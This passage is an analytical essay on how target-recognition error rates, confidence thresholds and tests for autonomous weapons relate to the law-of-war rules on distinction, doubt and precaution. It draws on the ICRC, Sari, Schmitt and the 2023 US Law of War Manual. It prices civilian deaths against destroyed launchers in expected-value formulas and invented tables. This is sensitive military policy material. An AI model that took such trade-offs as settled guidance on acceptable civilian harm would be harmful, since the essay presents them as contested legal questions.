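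A second look is also an option. At C = 19B, a vehicle that is 96% likely to be a launcher is just worth attacking, with an expected value of 0.2B. If a second look would settle the vehicle's identity, and a launcher would escape during that look one time in five, looking first has an expected value of 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.77B. The formula should therefore not be used to justify a quick shot when there is time to check.

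All of this requires p to be a real probability, and a model's score usually isn't one. If only 70% of vehicles that score 0.95 are launchers, attacking one when C = 19B has an expected value of −5B. The Air Force program of 2021 was far more overconfident than that. Developers can calibrate a model by replacing each score with the share of labelled examples with similar scores that the model identified correctly.

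Confidence scores that are accurate in a test can be wrong in a place with a different mix of vehicles. Suppose a score of 0.95 is accurate in a test where half the vehicles are launchers, so the odds that a vehicle with this score is a launcher are 19 to 1. In a town with 10 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, the same score gives odds of about 19 to 999, or a 1.9% chance. Unless someone estimates the local mix of vehicles and corrects for it, the weapon will fire at almost anything that resembles a launcher.

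### One weapon under each method

An invented munition makes the differences easier to see. It looks for launchers near a town and fires without an operator's approval. The force can set it to a low or a high threshold, or leave the job to crews who fly armed drones by remote control. The table assumes that every strike on a civilian vehicle kills someone, and gives the results for 10,000 flights:

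| | Crews | Munition, low threshold | Munition, high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers hit | 7,000 | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| Civilian vehicles hit | 80 | 50 | 5 |
| Safety rating per flight | High | High | Serious |
| Better than the crews? | | Yes | Yes |
| Net value if C = 19B | 5,480B | 8,050B | 7,905B |
| Net value if C = 100B | −1,000B | 4,000B | 7,500B |

Both settings pass the human baseline, so it gives the force no reason to choose the high threshold, even though the low one hits ten times as many civilian vehicles. Under the cost method, the high threshold is better only if C is more than about 22B, because it spares 45 civilian vehicles but hits 1,000 fewer launchers. Under the safety method, only the low threshold needs the signature of the service's top acquisition official, so a manager who wants to avoid seeking it has a reason to prefer the high one.

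The ratings also depend on how a programme handles uncertainty. If the 5 civilian vehicles come from a test of 10,000 flights, the 95% upper bound on the rate is slightly above 1 in 1,000, so the high threshold is rated a high risk again. The example bands use the actual or expected number of accidents, so a programme can follow them and ignore the bound. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, by staff at the Pentagon's AI office, is stricter and counts gaps in the understanding of a risk as part of the risk.

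A sensible programme would use the methods together. It would reject any setting that does worse than the people it replaces, either overall or on any protected class. It would then use a written value of C to choose between the remaining settings, and the confidence bound to decide which official has to sign. That official would be approving a stated judgement about civilian lives as well as a test result.

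### Publishing the limit

If a service announced before a trial that its munition may misidentify at most 1 in 1,000 ambulances, it would find it harder to relax the limit afterwards without explaining why. Legislators and allies could also compare weapons, and companies would know what limit to meet. The AI office's staff want the evidence for a system to support the confidence of both its users and those "subjected to the system". They were writing about AI in general, but for a weapon the second group includes civilians near the target.

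There is a strong case for keeping some numbers secret, such as recall on targets under camouflage nets and the decision threshold. An enemy who knows the threshold and can test decoys on a similar model knows how convincing a decoy has to be. Publishing a tolerated number of wrongful strikes is also politically risky, because opponents can use it to attack the government in the press. Officials who fear this may write a vaguer requirement or none at all.

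These arguments apply to different figures. Publishing a maximum false-positive rate for protected classes, with its confidence level and number of trials, would reveal little about how to defeat a weapon. It would not disclose the measured rate, which may be much lower, or how the software behaves in particular weather. It might tempt an enemy to disguise launchers as ambulances, but any promise to follow the law of war carries the same risk. The Pentagon has published its example bands for fatal accidents since 2012, and a limit for ambulances would be similar.

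If a government considers even that too sensitive, it could give the limit to a legislative committee or an auditor before the trial begins. The public would not learn the number, but somebody outside the programme would know whether it had changed.

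## Whether distinction and precaution can be turned into numbers

A strike can be illegal even if the munition stays below its error limit. The rules on distinction and precautions in Additional Protocol I contain no error rate, probability or confidence level. Compliance depends on what the people responsible for an attack could reasonably believe about the target and what they did to check it. But a weapon that selects targets by itself needs a threshold set before launch, so someone has to decide which thresholds are compatible with the rules.

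### What the rules require

| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 48 | The parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives |
| 50(1) | An attacker who is unsure whether somebody is a civilian must treat that person as one |
| 52(2) | An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time |
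| 52(3) | If there is doubt whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is contributing to military action, "it shall be presumed not to be so used" |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the targets are military objectives that the Protocol allows them to attack |

"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) explains that the drafters rejected an absolute duty to ensure correct identification as unrealistic. The duty therefore concerns conduct, not results. An officer who checks carefully and still hits a bus has not necessarily broken the rule, but one who fires at an unidentified vehicle and happens to destroy a launcher has. An error rate would count the first case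 as a failure and the second as a success.

Lawyers judge an attacker's belief by what a reasonable commander would have thought. In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series on the West Point law blog Articles of War, Michael Schmitt quotes this standard from the 2003 *Galić* judgment of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The judgment prohibits attacking a person when "it is not reasonable to believe" that the person is a combatant, given the attacker's circumstances and information. For a weapon with target recognition, that information includes the test report. A commander who knows that a munition was tested only in a desert has little basis for a reasonable belief about what it will hit in a snowy town.

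### How much doubt forbids an attack

States and experts disagree about how sure an attacker has to be. Sari and Schmitt report these standards:

| Standard | Source |
|---|---|
| Even slight doubt requires the attacker to seek more information | ICRC commentary on the Protocol |
| "Reasonable certainty" that the target is lawful | France and Spain |
| More likely than not that the target is lawful | Norway |
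| Civilians get the benefit of the doubt only if it is "substantial" | United Kingdom |
| An honest, good-faith belief that goes beyond "mere speculation" | United States |
| "Near certainty" | US counterterrorism strikes, as policy |

Many lawyers reject the ICRC's standard because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Only Norway's standard converts directly into a probability, which must be above 50%. Even 50% is hard to exceed when targets are rare. In the earlier scene with 10 launchers among 10,000 objects, software with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% was right in only 8% of its reports. A weapon that fired on every report would fail the Norwegian test. To pass, it would need a false-positive rate below 0.09%, and testers would need about 3,300 error-free trials to support that rate. The same software would pass easily in the scene with 5,000 targets, where 99% of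 its reports were correct.

The Norwegian figure is a minimum. A force that attacked 100 vehicles, each with a 51% chance of being a lawful target, would expect 49 of them not to be lawful targets. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, note in another post in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that Norway's manual also weighs the doubt against the importance of the attack and the consequences of not attacking.

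Schmitt wants the whole standard to work this way, with the acceptable uncertainty rising with the target's value and falling with the danger to civilians from misidentification. He would discount the target's value for doubt about its identity, whether the attack will destroy it, and whether destroying it will have the desired effect. Sari also thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold.

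Schmitt does not give a formula, but his approach resembles the cost formula in the previous section. Let V be the value of the desired effect and H the harm of attacking the wrong object. Let p be the probability that the target is lawful, d the chance that the attack destroys it, and e the chance that its destruction has the desired effect. The attacker then needs:

p × d × e × V > (1 − p) × H

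If H is 19 times V and the attack is certain to work, p must exceed 95%. If d is 80% and e is 50%, p must exceed 98%. With the same d and e, the minimum falls to 83% for a target ten times as valuable and to 19% for one 200 times as valuable, which would permit a strike on an object that is probably civilian. Schmitt avoids that result by also requiring the attacker to conclude that the target is a military objective. A sliding scale needs a fixed minimum of this kind, and Norway's 50% is an obvious candidate.

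### The American change of 2023

On 31 July 2023 the US Department of Defense revised its *Law of War Manual* to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The manual had previously denied that attackers had to presume civilian status, stating that such a presumption would require "a degree of certainty that would not account for the realities of war".

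The new American presumption is broader than the Protocol's in one respect that affects target recognition. Article 52(3) covers only objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, and Nasu and Watts say this excludes means of transport. On their reading, Article 52(3) does not presume a lorry of uncertain use to be civilian, although Article 50(1) still protects its driver in case of doubt. The American presumption covers the lorry too. Nasu and Watts criticise this breadth, arguing that the Protocol's rules apply only when there is doubt, while the manual makes civilian status the starting point for every attack.

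The revision did not specify how much certainty overcomes the presumption. Attackers may still act with "some doubt" if they decide in good faith, take feasible steps to verify the target and meet their other duties to reduce harm to civilians. The Department of Defense said that the law did not prevent commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance". In a further Articles of War post, a practitioner objected that legal advisers would have to tell commanders to presume civilian status without being able to say how much certainty was enough. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the old text, which forbade attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations" without defining where speculation ended.

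The meaning of "available" is also uncertain. Articles of War's commentary on the amendments points out that the manual still does not say "reasonably" available. At Minab, an analyst had remarked that the site seemed to be a school, but the remark was in a tool that was not connected to the main target database. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the remark was available to the officers who approved the strike, and no error rate for recognition software would settle the argument.

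The presumption of civilian status puts the burden of justifying an attack on the attacker. It is not an estimate of how many objects are civilian, so it is the same in a town with 10 launchers among 10,000 objects as on a battlefield where half the objects are targets. The local mix of objects does affect how much evidence the attacker needs.

### Why the law may need numbers

Engineers cannot program "reasonable certainty" into a munition without choosing a threshold, and if lawyers refuse to discuss the number, an engineer will choose it alone. Sari argues that a weapon that holds fire below a preset level of confidence gives proper effect to the rule on doubt, because it does not treat the object as a military objective. For him, the remaining question is whether a reasonable commander would accept that level in the circumstances. To judge that, the commander has to know how often the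 weapon is wrong at that level.

Sari says the duty to verify targets requires human involvement if people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than a machine, other things being equal. Suppose a munition attacks the wrong object in 2% of its attacks, and an operator's approval would lower that to 0.5% but delay each attack by ten seconds. Over 1,000 attacks, the operator would prevent 15 wrongful strikes. If the delay let 5 launchers escape, a commander could hardly justify leaving the operator out. If it let 600 escape, the commander would have a much better argument for doing so. The law gives no method for weighing these results, but without measurements the commander would have to guess both numbers.

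Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, describes the purpose of verification as lowering the probability that an attacker mistakes a civilian or a civilian object for a target. He looks for ways to do this when people decide which groups are lawful targets, choose a method and features for recognising them, classify individuals and locate them. On this view, testers can measure how many errors each precaution removes. Wolf's example is Lavender, whose operators reportedly checked only that a marked person was male. That check might have caught wrongly marked women, but it could not have caught wrongly marked men.

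### An average and a single attack

The main legal objection to relying on a test rate is that it describes many cases together, while the duty to verify applies to each one. Sari points out that although rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, this does not establish whether a detected object is a launcher or a lorry. In 2009 the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges rejected a defence based on the character of the zones under attack and required civilian and military targets to be distinguished case by case.

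This does not make group rates irrelevant. Doctors use them to interpret one patient's test result, and a commander can use them to judge one report. The difficulty is that the same vehicle belongs to several groups with different rates. Suppose software has made 1,000 launcher reports, of which 951 were correct:

| Place | Reports | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open desert | 900 | 891 | 99% |
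| Towns | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 951 | 95% |

A commander in a town should use the 60% figure, not the 95%. If the vehicle is beside a hospital, the rate for reports near hospitals would be more relevant still. But if there have been only ten such reports, all correct, the upper bound on their error rate is 26% at 95% confidence. The more closely the reports have to match the actual attack, the fewer there are to estimate the rate from. The commander also has to consider facts that no test covered, such as a radio message that an ambulance is on its way.

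A fixed level of certainty also fits poorly with the duty to do everything feasible. New Zealand's military manual, which Sari quotes, tells commanders to consider what reconnaissance is available, how complete and reliable their information is, and how risky it would be to gather more. Suppose the law required 95% certainty. An officer who is 97% sure would meet that standard, but could still break Article 57 by firing at once if another minute of drone video could settle the matter. If an officer under rocket fire is 90% sure and cannot learn more, firing would fall short of the standard even though the officer may have done everything feasible.

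According to an Articles of War post on automation, the meaning of "feasible" has also changed with new ways of gathering and combining information. A certainty level based on today's sensors could therefore become too lenient as sensors improve.

A numerical limit can also be used to excuse avoidable mistakes. If a manual tolerated errors in 5% of attacks, a force could attack 10,000 objects, hit 500 wrong ones and call the result acceptable, even if a minute's checking would have prevented most of those errors. Supporters of numerical limits can reply that under a standard such as "good faith", a force could make the same 500 errors without anyone counting them. That is a good reason to count errors, but it doesn't make an error excusable just because the total is still below 5%.

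### When the right label depends on conduct

Some legal categories are hard to test because they depend on what people intend. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A civilian who does this to help the enemy is directly participating in hostilities and is a lawful target for as long as that participation lasts, but one who does it for personal gain remains protected.

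The two thefts may look identical to a camera. Suppose they do, and 70% of such thieves are helping the enemy. Software that labels every thief a target will be wrong 30% of the time, and more training on those images cannot reduce that error. Testers could measure it only if they knew each thief's motive.

Surrender is also difficult to recognise, because a soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands can resemble one about to shoulder a weapon. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently or move towards the enemy to get medical care. States also disagree about what a white flag means. The ICRC lists France and Belgium among those that see it as surrender, and Canada and the United States among those that see it as a request to negotiate. Testers can film actors surrendering and measure how many the software recognises, but the actors will probably use clear gestures, so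 the measured rate could be much higher than the rate for frightened or injured people.

Human soldiers face the same ambiguities. Sari cites a reply from the legal scholar Diego Mauri that this is ultimately an objection to current technology, which machine learning may overcome. That could be true of raised hands, since a sharper image or a longer look may resolve the doubt. The reply is much less convincing for the thief, whose motive the image doesn't show. A guard at the base can shout a warning and watch the response, or ask an informant.

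Objects can also change status. A bus carrying troops to the front may be a military objective, but it becomes a civilian object again when the army returns it to ordinary use. The ICRC therefore distinguishes objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, missiles and radars, from those that are military only because of their use, purpose or location. Software can be trained to recognize a launcher by its appearance, but it can't determine from a picture of an empty bus whether the bus will carry soldiers or civilians that afternoon.

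### Which parts of verification can be measured

Sari divides the duty to verify into four elements: information gathering, reliability assessment, legal characterisation and individuation. Individuation means confirming that the object about to be attacked is the one to which the earlier checks relate. Tests can measure parts of this:

| Element | What testers can measure | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
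| Information gathering | How often a sensor detects a launcher, by range and weather | Whether another source would have revealed an error |
| Reliability assessment | How often reports with a given score are correct | Whether the enemy has found a new way to deceive the sensor |
| Legal characterisation | How often lawyers agree when given the same facts | Whether their shared answer is right |
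| Individuation | How often the software names the wrong vehicle or the tracker switches to another | Whether the vehicle's status has just changed |

Legal characterisation is the least suited to testing. In both of Sari's examples, people do this before launch, when they decide which categories of object the weapon may attack. The more directly the software can detect what makes an object a target, the more useful its error rate is to a lawyer.

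The first example is modelled on the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and searches for radar signals. Its operators load the signatures of hostile air-defence radars before launch. The weapon compares each signal with these signatures, dives at the radar if one matches, and aborts if the radar stops transmitting. Sari notes that the signal the weapon detects is also what defines the target category. Testers can transmit known signals and count the wrong matches, but a match gives no information about whether civilians are beside the radar.

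The second is based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that recognises targets by their appearance. Its manufacturer describes a standard use in which an operator assigns a target to each weapon. Sari imagines a similar system that searches an area for air-defence systems and artillery, ranks the targets it finds and chooses among them. It would use learned visual features as proxies for legally relevant ones, so testers would need to know how closely appearance matches legal status. If it could also adjust its target profiles as it learned, it might start to change the legal category that people had approved.

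A lawyer can separate recognition from legal status by multiplying two probabilities. The first is the chance that the object is what the software says it is. The second is the chance that an object of that kind is a lawful target at that place and time:

| Reported object | Correctly recognised | Lawful target if correctly recognised | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| Army-style lorry | 95% | 30% | 29% |

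The figures are invented. Recognition tests can supply the first probability, but the second has to come from intelligence about the area. A launcher might be a burnt-out wreck whose destruction offers no military advantage, and in this example most of the lorries have been sold to farmers. A buyer who saw only the recognition rates would think the software equally suitable for launchers and lorries.

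### Before launch or at the moment of attack

The ICRC and Sari disagree about when an autonomous weapon's users have to complete the legal checks. The ICRC says that people must assess the lawfulness of every possible strike when they activate the weapon, for the whole area and period in which it will operate. Sari replies that nobody can fully verify a target before the weapon has found one. He argues that if a person had to perform that final check, no autonomous weapon could comply with the law, a conclusion the ICRC itself does not accept.

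The two positions require different numbers. To assess a mission in advance, a commander needs to know the chance that at least one strike will hit the wrong object. If a swarm makes 100 strikes, each with an independent 1% chance of doing so, that chance is 63%. For Sari, the important figure is the weapon's confidence in its identification of each object just before it fires. A commander needs both figures, because a risk that is acceptable for one strike may be too high when repeated across a mission.

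The ICRC would deal with the difficulty of predicting so many strikes by allowing fewer kinds of target, smaller areas and shorter missions. Sari's position has a different weakness. He says that the required certainty depends on the military advantage and the risk from misidentification, but operators fix the weapon's confidence level before launch. They could set different levels for different places and target types. If a column of refugees then entered the area, a mistake would do more harm, but the level would stay the same unless the weapon could detect the change or call an operator.

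Sari recognises a related problem with proportionality, the rule against attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The weapon could return the decision to a person, which takes time. It could make the assessment itself, which he thinks current AI cannot do. Or it could abandon any attack that raises concern about civilian harm. This last option sets a casualty cut-off of zero, which testers can check by placing dummies near targets. If the software detects people 95% of the time, one in 20 attacks with bystanders present would still go ahead. Abandoning attacks this readily would also make the weapon much less useful, because most targets in a town have civilian objects near them.

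### A number as a minimum

One compromise is to require a maximum error rate without treating it as sufficient. For example, a state could forbid the use of any autonomous weapon unless tests support a false-positive rate below 0.1% for ambulances and for every other protected class. Commanders would still have to do everything feasible to verify each target. Sari proposes something similar without a figure. He would let a weapon do all of the verification only if it can verify targets above the threshold of doubt and the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely humanitarian harm.

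Critics can object that people under pressure will treat the minimum as sufficient. The state could require a record of what else the commander checked, although that helps only if somebody reads it. Critics can also object that a strict limit for software, with none for people, could keep out a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than the soldiers it would replace. The state should therefore measure the soldiers' error rates too, and could allow an exception if the software's are lower for every protected class.

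This compromise works best for errors that tests can measure, such as mistaking an ambulance for a launcher. It would give false reassurance about people who may be surrendering, because the state would have no reliable error rate to compare with the limit.

### Limits on places and targets

The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, in situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It also wants limits on the area, duration and scale of their use, and effective human supervision. These rules would replace many difficult legal judgements with conditions that a commander can check more easily. Apart from mines, most existing autonomous weapons already operate in roughly this way, attacking missiles, radars or warships, usually with a person supervising.

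The restriction on targets removes much of the uncertainty about legal status. The ICRC contrasts a weapon that searches for a type of enemy submarine, and is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, with one that searches for utility trucks used by soldiers and could easily hit similar trucks carrying civilians. But even if the rules allow attacks only on launchers, software can still mistake a lorry for one. The state therefore still needs an error limit, and the restriction on places reduces the number of civilian vehicles to which that limit applies.

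A military could reasonably object to the proposed restriction because supply trucks are often valuable targets and a force fighting in towns cannot wait for civilians to leave. The restriction covers only weapons that select targets by themselves, so a person could still choose a supply truck and attack it with a guided missile. The restriction would hinder a military most where jamming prevents the person from seeing the truck or controlling the weapon.

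### A ban on targeting people

The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, whatever their measured error rates. It has difficulty imagining realistic combat in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of violating the law. The precedent is the anti-personnel mine, which also reacts to a person's presence regardless of who the person is. States first restricted these mines, and many later agreed to ban them.

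On Sari's reasoning, what matters is how well a machine performs the required checks, and a ban would rule out a future weapon that recognised surrender better than frightened soldiers do. The ICRC gives reasons for a ban that do not depend on average performance in battle. Armed groups or police could acquire such weapons, and others could modify them for uses that no test covered. It also argues that a prohibition works best before a weapon is widely used. On present evidence, the case for a ban is stronger than the case for an error limit, because nobody has shown how to measure the errors that matter most.

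A ban on targeting people would still leave some people at risk. A weapon that attacks only tanks can kill a crew trying to surrender, and one that mistakes a bus for a launcher can kill everyone inside. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC therefore asked states in August to add both the ban and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. An earlier draft of the UN group's text had included that limit, but it was gone from the group's draft report by July.

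The states' November agreement to hold more talks did not open treaty negotiations on either proposal. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia refused the word "negotiate", and the states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".
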